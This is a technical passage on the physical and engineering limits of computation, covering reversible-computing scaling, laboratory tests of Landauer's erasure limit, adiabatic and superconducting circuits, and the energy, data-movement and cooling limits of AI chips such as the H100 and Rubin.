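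Reversible designs are faster only above a certain size. In Earley's example, the particles attempt one move per second in a sphere one metre in radius that radiates 500 watts per square metre. To use the whole heat allowance, the particles need a bias of about 0.4, at which each net step wastes more than kT ln 2. An irreversible machine erasing one bit per step could therefore run slightly faster. By the same formulas, the reversible machine overtakes it at a radius of about 1.5 metres. If the particles attempted 1,000 moves per second, that radius would be 1.5 millimetres.

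Better cooling raises both limits. At the 86 watts per square centimetre calculated earlier for an H100's silicon, the one-litre sphere could release about 42 kilowatts of heat, as much as 60 H100s. That would allow about 1.4 × 10^25 erasures per second, nearly 1,900 times as many as cooling by radiation allows. The reversible limit for the particles in the table would rise only about 19 times, to 10^24 net steps per second. By then almost all of each particle's 1,000 moves per second would go forward, so raising the limit further would require faster particles.

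Pumping coolant through the interior can remove heat faster, but the coolant must enter and leave through the surface. Water that warms by 10 degrees while flowing at one metre per second carries away about 4,200 watts per square centimetre of pipe opening. Cooling of this kind would let an irreversible machine run far faster, but its maximum rate would still grow only in proportion to its surface area.

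A machine that cools by radiation can erase fewer bits per second when it runs colder. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls in proportion to temperature, but the radiated power falls with the fourth power of temperature, so a sphere at 150 kelvin could erase only an eighth as many bits per second as the same sphere at 300 kelvin. Refrigeration does not avoid this limit, because an ideal refrigerator uses just enough energy to bring the total heat released per bit back up to kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the surroundings that finally absorb the heat.

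Earley estimates that existing computers use about 10^8 times the Landauer limit per operation, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate 10^9 times. The maximum rate of operations still scales with surface area in any machine that releases a fixed amount of heat per operation, even if that amount is far above the limit. More heat per operation lowers the rate in proportion.

### Internal noise and astronomical sizes

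Noise from outside a machine enters through its surface, so the cooling system can keep up with it at any size. Internal noise is harder to deal with because radioactive decay and thermal fluctuations damage parts throughout the volume, and every repair releases heat. In a large enough machine, repairs would release as much heat as the machine can remove, and the useful volume could then grow only in proportion to the surface. Earley concludes that reversible machines keep their advantage up to a size that depends on how rare these internal errors are.

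Gravity changes the scaling at much larger sizes. A sphere with the density of water would collapse into a black hole at a radius of around 4 × 10^11 metres, or 2.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. To avoid collapse, the mass of a larger machine can grow only in proportion to its radius. The rate of reversible computation depends on the square root of the product of surface area and mass, so it now grows as R^(3/2). The best shape is a hollow shell, which also limits the gravitational slowdown seen from far away to a factor of three.

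At still larger sizes, the surface can release all the heat that the available mass could produce. The quantum limit on that mass then sets the maximum rate of computation, which grows only in proportion to R for both reversible and irreversible machines. The quantum limit is also the stricter limit in extremely small machines, typically less than a nanometre across, whose surface is large compared with their volume.

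### Communication and shared memory

The √(AV) result counts steps that the parts take independently. In the second part of *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley considers what happens when the parts have to exchange results. He compares two reversible processors to wagons on crossing railway tracks. Each wagon controls a barrier on the other's track, so they can pass the crossing only if both are there at once. The wagons move back and forth at random with only a slight forward bias, so one that arrives early will probably roll back before the other comes.

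An ordinary processor waits, but waiting is irreversible because the processor keeps no record of how long it waited, which it would need to run backwards. It could count the time and later undo the count, but Earley shows that this does not avoid the delay.

The chance of finding one wagon at the crossing is roughly b, so the chance of finding both is roughly b². If a processor attempts λ moves per second, an ordinary net step takes 1/(bλ) seconds, while an exchange takes at least about 1/(b²λ). In the one-litre machine in the table, the bias is about 0.05, so a step takes 19 milliseconds and an exchange takes about 0.4 seconds. In the 1,000-litre machine, a step takes 61 milliseconds and an exchange takes nearly 4 seconds. Earley describes communication as "freezing out" as machines grow. If every step required an exchange, the total rate would grow only with area, as in an irreversible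 machine.

One remedy is to give a few processors a larger share of the energy. About √(AV) of them can then exchange results at any one time without this delay, although the total number of processors grows with V. Another is to schedule every exchange in advance. Earley accepts that this would avoid the penalty if arrival times were exactly predictable, but argues that noise makes such precision impossible in practice. The penalty therefore matters most for machines that are very large, have very little energy per part and are hard to synchronize.

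The third part of *Engines of Parsimony* finds a similar problem with shared supplies such as memory. A molecular processor has little memory of its own and would have to borrow blank units from a common pool. Each withdrawal leaves the pool emptier, which makes the next less likely by chance, and the weak driving force can overcome only a small imbalance. In the simplest scheme, processors can use less than a fraction 2b of the pool, which is about 10% in the one-litre machine and 3% in the 1,000-litre one.

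Earley tried several other arrangements. The best gave access to nearly the whole pool, but each exchange took about 1/√b times as long as an ordinary step, which is more than four times as long in the one-litre machine. Earley conjectures that no scheme can do better, but has not proved it.

### The extra cost of fast erasure

A bit can be erased at the Landauer limit only if the process is extremely slow. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control*, calculated the minimum work for fast erasure. In their model, a particle in a fluid stores a bit by being to the left or right of a central point. A controller can tilt the trap that holds the particle or change its curvature, and must get the particle to the right-hand side with a given probability. For a short duration τ,

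minimum work ≈ C₀/τ + C₁.

C₀ depends on how easily the particle moves, how widely its starting position varies and how reliable the erasure must be. The shape of the trap affects C₀ only through the starting position, but it affects C₁ directly.

In the simplest case, the trap acts like a spring and the erasure must succeed 99.9% of the time. If the erasure takes a tenth of the time the particle needs to settle in the trap, the formula gives about 11 kT, or 16 times the Landauer limit. If it takes a hundredth of that time, the formula gives about 92 kT, or 133 times the limit.

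The heat released also depends on how finely the controller can shape the trap. With complete control, it could move the particle only when the particle was on the wrong side. A controller that can only tilt and bend the trap moves the particle wherever it starts, which doubles the leading term in the heat released as the required reliability approaches certainty.

An irreversible computer that worked close to the Landauer limit would therefore also need many slow parts. Fewer, faster parts would use more energy per erasure, which would lower the total erasure rate that the computer's surface could support.

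### Extra costs in circuits

A gate can waste energy even if it works very slowly. Condon and colleagues assign each gate a heat function, which gives the average heat the gate releases for each possible input. The second law constrains these functions, but a designer can make a gate release very little heat for a common input if it releases more for a rare one.

If a bit is 0 in 99% of cases, the best gate for erasing it releases heat equal to 0.014 times the Landauer limit for a 0 and 6.6 times the limit for a 1, an average of 0.08. If 0 and 1 turn out to be equally common, the same gate releases an average of 3.3 times the limit, while a gate designed for that case would release only 1. The difference of 2.3 is the mismatch cost, the extra heat a device releases when its inputs have different probabilities from those it was designed for.

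*Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* (Abeywardena and Draper, 2026) applies this idea to decoders that repair damaged data. The messages in the title are numbers passed between steps of the decoding algorithm, so the paper does not calculate the heat released by communication between computers. Its example is a small code that protects four bits of data by sending seven, yet the main program has over 4.2 million possible states. The minimum heat released by the same decoding steps varied with which starting probabilities suited the hardware and with whether the decoder could repair the damage. The calculation leaves out the heat released by copying data in memory.

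A gate can also waste energy when it lacks access to information held elsewhere. Suppose two distant memory cells hold copies of the same random bit. Erasing one copy loses no information overall, since the other remains. But a device that can reach only the cell being erased cannot use the other to undo the copy, so it still has to release kT ln 2 of heat. Condon and colleagues call this a modularity cost.

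A parallel circuit can waste more energy than a serial one. Condon and colleagues compared two ways to check whether n random bits are all 1, using gates that combine two bits at a time and then erasing the inputs and intermediate results. A tree-shaped circuit combines the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about log₂ n rounds, or 10 for 1,024 bits. A chain adds one bit at a time to a running result, which takes 1,023 rounds for the same input. The energy the tree wastes beyond the Landauer limit for the whole task grows in proportion to n, while the chain's waste stays below a fixed amount however large n is.

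The difference comes from how predictable the intermediate results are. In the chain, the running result is 1 only if every bit so far has been 1. After ten bits the chance is less than one in a thousand, so erasing the result takes almost no energy. Half the gates in the tree combine two fresh random bits, so their outputs are much less predictable.

The trade-off applies to these two circuits and this set of gates. Condon and colleagues also describe a circuit that can sort data without this waste when every order is equally likely. Their best cases assume that engineers could build a gate with any heat function the second law allows, and that every gate works infinitely slowly. Gates running at any real speed would give off additional heat.

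## Laboratory tests of the energy needed to erase and reuse bits

For about half a century after Landauer published his principle, nobody had instruments that could test it on a single bit, because the energies are so small. The Landauer limit is 0.69 kT, and kT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Since 2012, several groups have measured erasure at this scale. Ordinary chips waste far more energy than the limit, and engineers have separately built circuits that recover some of that wasted energy.

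### A bead in a laser trap

Researchers in Lyon published the first test in 2012, and Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) gave a full account in *Information and thermodynamics*. Their bit was a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam switched 10,000 times per second between two points about a micrometre apart, creating two wells with a barrier between them. The bead represented 0 in the left well and 1 in the right.

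At high laser power, the barrier was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT, which cut the crossing time to about 10 seconds. They then moved the water past the trap at a steadily increasing speed, which pushed the bead towards the left well wherever it had started. Finally, they stopped the flow and raised the barrier again.

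The researchers inferred the heat from the bead's motion. A camera recorded the bead's position 502 times per second, to within about 5 nanometres. They calculated the drag force from the bead's size, the water's viscosity and the speed of the flow. They then multiplied this force by the distance the bead moved in each interval and added up the results to get the work done on the bead. The two wells were equally deep, so on average all of this work ended up as heat in the water. The calculation left out the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which should average zero if the barrier changes slowly. In simulations, the omitted heat was about 10% of the Landauer limit.

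After a few hundred repetitions at each setting, the average heat fitted the formula

heat ≈ kT × (ln 2 + 8.15/τ),

where τ is the duration of the push in seconds. This gives 2.3 kT for a 5-second push and 0.97 kT for a 30-second one. When the researchers let the data determine the constant term too, they got 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.69. The uncertainty of each measurement was about 0.15 kT.

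The limit applies only to the average heat released per erasure. Single erasures sometimes released less heat than the limit, and a few absorbed heat, because random impacts from water molecules pushed the bead in the needed direction.

The bead also ended up in the wrong well in at least 5% of runs, mostly because it could escape while the barrier was rising. An unreliable erasure loses less information, so the minimum heat it must release is lower. One 40-second push succeeded only about 80% of the time. The limit at that success rate is 0.19 kT, and the measured average was 0.26 kT. For the main results, the researchers averaged only the successful runs to approximate perfect erasure.

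### Feedback traps, magnets and cantilevers

A later experiment replaced the two laser spots with a feedback trap, which measures a particle's position and applies the force that a two-well trap would exert there, so experimenters can choose the shape of the wells freely. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) used this method to confirm that erasing information requires work.

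*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong et al., 2014) tested a kind of bit closer to those in practical storage devices. Each bit was a tiny magnetic island whose magnetisation could point either way along one axis. One magnetic field lowered the barrier between the two directions and another selected the final state. The energy lost, calculated from magnetic measurements, agreed with the Landauer limit to within two standard deviations.

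The most precise of these tests used a cantilever, a microscopic lever that vibrates about a thousand times per second in air. A laser instrument measured its deflection, and a circuit reversed a small voltage whenever the lever crossed the midpoint, so that it behaved as if it had two wells. *Information and thermodynamics* (2021), by Dago, Pereda and colleagues, reported coming within 1% of the limit in erasures as short as 100 milliseconds. In the bead test, the heat was still about 40% above the limit when erasure took 30 seconds.

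Another kind of experiment tested the theory's prediction that operations that lose no information can release less than kT ln 2 of energy. According to *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), researchers moved charge through a resistor without erasing known information and measured energy losses far below that amount.

### Faster erasure

Erasing a bit faster takes more energy for two reasons. *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes* (2021) found that when the bit moves through a thick fluid, as the bead did, the extra energy goes mainly into drag. A cantilever in air meets little drag, but it exchanges heat with its surroundings slowly, so a fast erasure warms it, which increases the work needed to finish the erasure.

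If the erasure is too quick for any heat to escape, the lever's temperature doubles. *Adiabatic computing for optimal thermodynamic efficiency of information processing* (2023) showed that the minimum work then rises from 0.69 kT to 1 kT, where T is the temperature of the surroundings. The lever stays warm for some time afterwards, which affects the next erasure if it follows at once. *Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures* (2023) studied this case.

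In September 2026, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues published *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*. To find better ways of erasing the cantilever's bit, they trained a neural network on a simulation of the cantilever to choose how the wells should move, penalising both energy use and failed erasures. They then ran the resulting sequences of movements on the real cantilever, which had a vibration period of 0.9 milliseconds and took about two periods to settle.

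For slow erasures, the learned sequences used about as much energy as a simple hand-designed one, and the energy used above the limit was inversely proportional to the duration. The learned sequences did much better for fast erasures. They failed only 0.1% to 1% of the time at speeds where the simple one had become unreliable, though even that rate would be far too high for a computer's memory. In earlier work on erasures lasting a single period, the group had cut the energy to a quarter of what the simple sequence used.

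To judge how much room for improvement remained, Barros and colleagues calculated the energy for an idealised procedure. A demon reads the bit, does nothing if it is already correct, and otherwise moves the lever across at constant speed. Counting the energy needed to clear the demon's memory, the average for a very fast erasure is about

kT × (1 + 1.1/τ),

with τ now in vibration periods. An erasure lasting one period would take about 2.1 kT, or three times the Landauer limit. The measured energies were above this figure but close to it. In simulations of a lever with half the damping, fast erasures took less energy still.

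The cantilever results support the trade-off between speed and heat that Cai and colleagues calculated for a particle in a fluid, though the lever's inertia changes the numbers. The relevant timescale is the device's settling time, which can be much shorter in a smaller device, so the results do not imply that every memory needs milliseconds.

### An erasure below the limit

In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) erased a bit stored in a cantilever using an average of 0.54 kT of work, 78% of the Landauer limit. Their circuit waited to reverse the voltage until the lever had gone slightly past the midpoint. Each crossing then took a little energy out of the lever, which cooled it below the temperature of the surrounding air. Reversing the voltage early warmed the lever and raised the work to about 0.9 kT.

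The experiment did not violate Landauer's principle, because the lever was no longer the only memory. The circuit acted as a Maxwell's demon, since it had to store which well the lever had been in to shift the switching point in the right direction. Dago and Bellon illustrate this with an extreme case in which the delay is so long that the lever never leaves its starting well. The measured work would be zero, but the circuit would hold a full bit about the lever's position, and erasing that bit would require exactly kT ln 2 of energy.

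### Energy the measurements leave out

All these figures include only the energy exchanged with the bit, not the power that runs the equipment. *Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) objects that changing the shape of a trap takes at least several kT of work, which the experimenters ignored. On this view, the early tests confirmed only that changing the volume available to a particle changes its free energy, the energy available for work, by kT ln 2.

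The omitted energy can far exceed the Landauer limit. The laser beam in the bead experiment carried at least 15 milliwatts, so during a 40-second push it delivered about 0.6 joules, or 2 × 10^20 times the limit. Almost none of that energy was needed to move the bead, and a better apparatus could use far less. Equipment losses also add to the total heat, so they cannot bring it below the minimum. The objection therefore weakens claims about practical memories more than it weakens the principle itself. The tests show how little energy a bit can exchange with its surroundings during erasure, but nobody has run a complete memory device near the limit.

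### Returning charge to the supply

Ordinary chips lose energy mainly by moving electric charge. In CMOS, the standard chip technology, a bit is represented by whether a small capacitance C is charged to a voltage V. Charging it from a constant-voltage supply releases ½CV² as heat in the transistors and wires and stores another ½CV², which also becomes heat when the bit changes back.

An adiabatic circuit instead raises the supply voltage gradually. If charging takes a time t through a resistance R, the current is CV/t and the heat is the current squared times R times t, which comes to

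CV² × RC/t.

Lowering the supply voltage gradually lets the stored charge flow back to the supply for reuse. If charging and discharging each take ten times RC (the circuit's resistance times its capacitance), together they waste about a fifth as much energy as in an ordinary circuit.

This saving requires running the chip more slowly. Hannah Earley, who derived the scaling laws for reversible machines and is now chief technology officer of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. That is the energy used per second, because each operation wastes half as much energy and the chip does half as many operations in that time. If the work can be done in parallel, two chips running at half speed could match the original's throughput on half the power.

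The charge can return only if the circuit has a path for it, which generally means undoing the computation that put it there. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing such circuits, lists the resulting overhead as extra wires, unwanted outputs and additional steps to reverse intermediate results. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) describes another disadvantage. Each gate in its design produces both a result and its opposite, so one of the two outputs charges and discharges every cycle. An ordinary gate uses this energy only when its output changes. If that happens in one cycle out of ten, the adiabatic gate must cut the loss per switch more than tenfold to use less energy than the ordinary gate.

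### The Ice River chip

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, was made in 2025 using a 22-nanometre CMOS process. It combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit in which energy moves back and forth much as in a swinging pendulum. The resonator supplies a voltage that ramps up, holds steady and ramps down. As the voltage ramps down, the resonator takes back charge from the logic, and a driver circuit replaces the lost energy. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of a report in the trade publication EE Times, the chip ran at 500 MHz.

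Quantum Zeitgeist gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, a circuit that adds binary numbers. The factor compares the power lost with a conventional square-wave driver to the power lost with the resonator. Anything above 1 is a net saving:

| Circuit | Recovery factor | Energy used, compared with a square-wave driver | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitor array | 1.77 | 56% | 44% |
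| Adder | 1.41 | 71% | 29% |

The adder's figure matches the roughly 30% saving reported in TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*. Simulations had predicted a 50% saving.

On Ice River, a small circuit recovered more energy than its resonator wasted. The test compared two ways of driving a circuit, so it does not establish that the adder uses less energy than the best ordinary adder, or that it is as fast or as small. Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that the company had concentrated on the resonator and left the logic simple and unoptimised. The company intended a second chip to aim for competitive performance, power and area. None of the 2026 titles on Vaire's own list of articles announces results from that chip.

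The saving is also unrelated to the Landauer limit. By Earley's estimate, computers use about 10^8 times the limit per operation, and dividing that by 1.41 still gives about 7 × 10^7 times the limit.

Other groups had built working adiabatic chips before. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) counts about a dozen such research programmes, none of which scaled the technology up enough for commercial use. DeBenedictis thinks the main obstacle was energy lost in the inductors, the coils that store energy between cycles. A reversible chip still moves about as much energy in and out of its logic as an ordinary one, so even a small percentage loss in the power supply can cancel much of the benefit.

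### Superconducting circuits and their cooling

Superconductors carry steady currents without resistance, which makes them attractive for this purpose. DeBenedictis proposes inductors that fit more tightly together because they store energy in the motion of the charge carriers instead of in a magnetic field. The logic would still use CMOS transistors.

The first application would be in equipment that must already be kept cold. Horse Ridge, a chip for controlling quantum computers, gives off between 10 and 165 milliwatts at 4 kelvin. DeBenedictis calculates that one layer of superconducting inductors over the same area could handle 425 milliwatts at 1 GHz. A large AI chip such as NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers. The inductor figures come from design calculations that assume converting a circuit to reversible logic does not enlarge it, although DeBenedictis expects it probably would.

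Superconducting memory has come closer to the Landauer limit. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a bit stored in a tiny whirlpool of superconducting current. Flipping the bit takes an estimated five times the limit's energy. The memory works at about 4 kelvin (-269 °C), where kT is about a seventieth of its room-temperature value.

Even an ideal refrigerator needs at least 71 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature to room temperature. Amir puts the memory's claimed advantage over current chips at a factor of a million, not counting the energy used for cooling. Ideal cooling would reduce that to about 14,000, and real refrigerators would reduce it further.

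## Measured energy and data movement in chips and in the brain

The AI chips on sale in 2026 use ordinary CMOS circuits, which turn the energy of each switched bit into heat. How much a chip can compute per second therefore depends on how much energy its operations take, how much data they need and how fast the cooling system can remove heat. Engineers can measure all three. They can also measure the brain's power consumption, but not how many operations it performs.

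### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Until the mid-2000s, chip makers could shrink transistors and raise clock speeds with each generation while keeping the heat per square centimetre manageable. They relied on Dennard scaling, the rule that a transistor's power per unit of area stays constant if its dimensions and voltage shrink by the same factor.

The power a circuit uses for switching is proportional to CV²f, where C is the capacitance it charges, V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second. If all lengths and the voltage shrink to 0.7 times their previous values, C falls to 0.7 and V² to 0.49 times theirs, so each switch takes about a third as much energy. The smaller transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often, so it uses 0.49 times as much power. Its area also shrinks to 0.49 times what it was, so the power density is unchanged.

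Dennard scaling ended when voltage stopped falling. If voltage stays constant in the same example, power per transistor does not fall and power density doubles. Even with no increase in clock speed, power density rises by about 40%.

Miller (2016), in *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications*, explains why operating voltages stopped falling and had settled at around 0.8 volts by 2016. An energy barrier holds back current in a transistor that is switched off, and lowering the operating voltage lowers this barrier. When the barrier is not far above the thermal energy of the electrons, some of them cross it and current leaks continuously. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, leakage increases tenfold for every 60 millivolts the barrier is lowered, so lowering it by 0.3 volts would multiply the leakage by 100,000.

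According to Markov, Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because its power density would have required awkward cooling. Industry forecasts had predicted 10 GHz for 45-nanometre processors, but the chips ran at 3 to 4 GHz. Clock speeds have not recovered since. SemiAnalysis gives 2.38 GHz for Rubin, the GPU in NVIDIA's current Vera Rubin racks.

Transistors could switch much faster than processor clocks require. Miller estimates that a logic gate driving three others switches in about 3 picoseconds, less than a hundredth of a clock cycle at 3 GHz.

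Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, measured how power limits the speed of NVIDIA's B200, a recent GPU with a power cap of 1,000 watts. When a large matrix multiplication reaches the cap, the chip's firmware lowers the clock speed and voltage until power is within the cap. For the first few hundred milliseconds after an idle period, the chip may exceed the cap, and the same multiplication runs 13% to 21% faster. Even then, the clock runs at only about 1.4 GHz, whereas SemiAnalysis lists 1.9 GHz for this generation of chips.

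Since the mid-2000s, manufacturers have gained speed mainly by adding parallel units. A slower clock allows a lower voltage, and the two reductions in power multiply. Two cores running at half speed and 80% of the voltage can do the work of one full-speed core using 64% of the power, if the work divides evenly between them.

### Energy per operation and per bit moved

The table gives typical energies in femtojoules (fJ), or 10^-15 joules. A picojoule (pJ) is 1,000 femtojoules. The figures come from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which takes several of them from Miller.

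| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 fJ |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | about 150 fJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 fJ |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1,000 to 10,000 fJ |
| Reading one bit from memory | about 5,000 fJ |

The table's figures are orders of magnitude, and not all are measurements. Miller's figures for crossing the chip and reading memory are projections for 2017. An H100 running at its peak 16-bit rate uses about 700 fJ per operation, nearly five times the table's figure for the arithmetic alone, because the chip's total power also covers memory, control circuits and data movement.

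A 16-bit operation on two numbers needs 32 bits of input. Reading those bits from memory takes about 160 pJ, roughly 1,000 times the energy of the operation. Bringing them from the far side of the chip takes about 19 pJ, nearly 130 times the energy of the operation. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives a larger ratio of about 64,000, based on about 20 fJ to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 million fJ to fetch them from memory. Addition takes less energy than multiplication, which partly explains the difference.

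### Why wires cost more than logic

A long wire takes more energy to switch than a logic gate because the wire has far more capacitance. Wires on a chip have about 2 picofarads of capacitance per centimetre. Shrinking a chip hardly changes this figure because it depends on the proportions of the wires and the gaps between them. Each time the voltage on one centimetre of wire changes by 0.8 volts, the circuit turns ½CV², or 640 fJ, into heat, close to the 600 fJ in the table. By Miller's figures, a small modern transistor and its immediate connections have a capacitance of at least 60 attofarads, more than 30,000 times less than that centimetre of wire.

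Smaller transistors save energy on logic, but a signal crossing the whole chip still has to charge the same length of wire. Thin wires also have high resistance. The delay along a wire depends on its resistance times its capacitance, and both grow with length, so doubling the length quadruples the delay. To reduce this delay, designers divide long wires with amplifiers called repeaters, which also use energy. Markov reported in 2014 that 50% to 80% of the gates in high-performance chips were repeaters, and that wires and repeaters used 30% to 60% of a chip's energy.

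An AI chip can avoid much of this expense by using each number many times after fetching it. Liu and colleagues analysed the energy a B200 used to multiply two 8-bit matrices, each 8,192 numbers on a side. Every number in the inputs takes part in 8,192 multiplications. With the standard software, data movement took only 17.9% of the energy:

- 8.0% for reading from the cache, a store of recently used data on the chip
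- 3.8% for reading from main memory
- 3.1% for transfers between the two pieces of silicon that make up the chip
- 3.0% for receiving data at the cores

These figures leave out the wires inside the cores, so the share of energy used by all wires is higher. The breakdown comes from a model fitted to measurements. The model predicted the total energy of other programs with an average error of 0.69%, but nobody can directly measure the energy of each path.

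Liu and colleagues then rearranged the calculation so that the cores fetched less data, which cut data movement's share to 12.6%. Their version needed 0.6% more clock cycles than the best one in NVIDIA's library but used 5.6% less energy. It ran about 5% faster, because using less energy per cycle let the chip raise its clock speed without exceeding the power cap.

### Arithmetic intensity

Fetching data takes time as well as energy. Arithmetic intensity is the arithmetic done per byte of data moved, and a chip can reach its peak rate only if this ratio is high enough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated the threshold for an H100. At 8-bit precision the chip can do about 10^15 multiply-adds per second, each of which counts as two FLOPs. Its memory can supply 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second. To reach its peak rate, the chip must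 therefore do about 299 multiply-adds per byte moved.

Multiplying two square matrices with n numbers on a side takes n³ multiply-adds. At one byte per number, reading both matrices and writing the result moves at least 3n² bytes, so the arithmetic intensity is n/3. It reaches 299 when n is about 896. With smaller matrices, the arithmetic units have to wait for memory, and at n = 300 the chip can reach only about a third of its peak rate.

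Generating text for one user has a much lower arithmetic intensity, because the chip uses each parameter it reads from memory in only one multiply-add per token. If parameters take one byte each, the H100 can reach about a third of one percent of its peak arithmetic rate. Serving many users at once raises the intensity, because the chip can read a parameter once and use it for all of them.

The threshold is higher for NVIDIA's Rubin than for the H100, because Rubin's arithmetic rate is almost nine times as high but its memory bandwidth is less than six times as high. According to NVIDIA, Rubin can do 8.75 × 10^15 multiply-adds per second at 8-bit precision, and its memory supplies 19.2 × 10^12 bytes per second. The threshold is therefore 456 multiply-adds per byte, which multiplying two square matrices reaches when they are about 1,370 on a side.

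Dividing a matrix multiplication among many GPUs lowers its arithmetic intensity. Suppose 1,000 GPUs share the multiplication of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, with each of the problem's three dimensions cut into ten parts. Each GPU then multiplies blocks about 819 on a side, which is below the threshold for both chips. Adding more GPUs would make the blocks smaller, and each GPU would spend a larger share of its time waiting for data.

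### How much conventional chips could still improve

Ho and colleagues estimated the highest energy efficiency that conventional CMOS chips could reach. They considered 4-bit operations, the least precise arithmetic that seemed useful for AI, and added up the energy an operation would need in a chip optimised for efficiency. They examined three sources of energy loss.

**Switching transistors.** A transistor needs an energy barrier well above the Landauer limit to work reliably despite thermal noise. Ho and colleagues assumed 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch, about 10 to 350 times the limit. One circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs at least 368 transistors, which they rounded down to 300 because designers can often save some by treating the circuit as a whole. They assumed that an operation takes between 30 switches, if only a tenth of the transistors switch, and 3,000, if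 all of them switch and the circuit is ten times as large. If switching were the only use of energy, this would allow between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule.

**Charging wires.** The energy per operation is the capacitance per metre, times the average wire length, times the number of wires charged, times the voltage squared. Ho and colleagues assumed that engineers could reduce the capacitance by at most a factor of ten. They used wire lengths of 12.5 to 190 nanometres, one wire per transistor switch, and voltages between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. These values give between 2.4 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^19 operations per joule. The range printed in the paper is narrower, apparently because they mistakenly left the voltage unsquared, but the paper's final estimate fits the squared formula.

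By Ho and colleagues' figures, 80 billion transistors of an older, flat type would leak about 520 watts. The same number of the fin-shaped transistors that manufacturers adopted in the 2010s would leak only about 0.01 watts, so the researchers left leakage out of the final calculation.

They then drew random values from these ranges many times and combined the results. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. This is about 2 × 10^-16 joules per operation, or about 74,000 times the Landauer limit for a single bit.

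To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of its precision, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit for 16-bit operations is then 2.9 × 10^14 per joule, about 207 times the H100's peak efficiency.

The same calculation for Rubin uses NVIDIA's peak rates and the maximum chip power of 2,300 watts that SemiAnalysis reports:

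| Precision | Estimated limit, operations per joule | H100 | Rubin | Limit ÷ Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^12 | about 170 |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.9 × 10^12 | 7.6 × 10^12 | about 150 |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | – | 1.5 × 10^13 | about 310 |

The remaining factor is largest at 4-bit precision because Rubin does only about nine times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones, while the conversion uses a factor of sixteen. NVIDIA advertises a 4-bit rate that is over 40% higher, but the chip can approach it only by skipping zeros in the data, so the table uses the rate for ordinary dense matrices. Given the fivefold uncertainty in the limit, the remaining room for improvement could be anywhere from about 30 to 1,500 times.

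A chip's useful efficiency depends on more than its peak arithmetic per joule. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that early Vera Rubin racks running the language model DeepSeek R1 delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of racks from the previous generation. The chips' peak number of 4-bit operations per joule had at most about doubled, according to SemiAnalysis's figures. The rest of the gain must have come from other improvements, such as faster memory.

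The estimated limit applies only to digital chips that store bits as electric charge, dissipate its energy as heat and keep memory separate from logic. It does not cover reversible circuits, optical links or memory that does arithmetic in place. Miller, for example, thinks optical links could reduce the energy needed to send a bit over distances of one centimetre to ten metres from picojoules to about 10 fJ. Measurements can show how far current chips are from the limit, but the limit depends on judgements about what engineers could achieve with transistors, wires and voltages.

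### Rack power and cooling

Chips have become more efficient, but each one also draws more power, and manufacturers pack them more tightly. According to TweakTown's *AI servers of the future*, the average data-centre rack drew about 8.2 kilowatts in 2020, while NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack draws 132. A rack of its successor, Vera Rubin, draws roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts or more, according to *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi.

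Removing 230 kilowatts with a coolant that warms by 10 degrees takes about 5.5 litres of water or 19 cubic metres of air per second. The GPU trays in the GB200 rack used liquid for 85% of their cooling and fans for the rest. SemiAnalysis reports that the Vera Rubin trays have no fans. Coolant flows through a metal plate on each GPU, in channels spaced 100 micrometres apart, down from 150, which gives the liquid more surface from which to absorb heat. NVIDIA specifies coolant entering at 45 °C, which is warm enough for outdoor air to cool it without refrigeration in most climates.

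A Rubin GPU has two main pieces of silicon, each about 8.6 square centimetres, roughly the largest area a chip-printing machine can expose at once. If all of the GPU's 2,300 watts left through these two pieces, the heat flow would be about 134 watts per square centimetre, compared with 86 for the H100.

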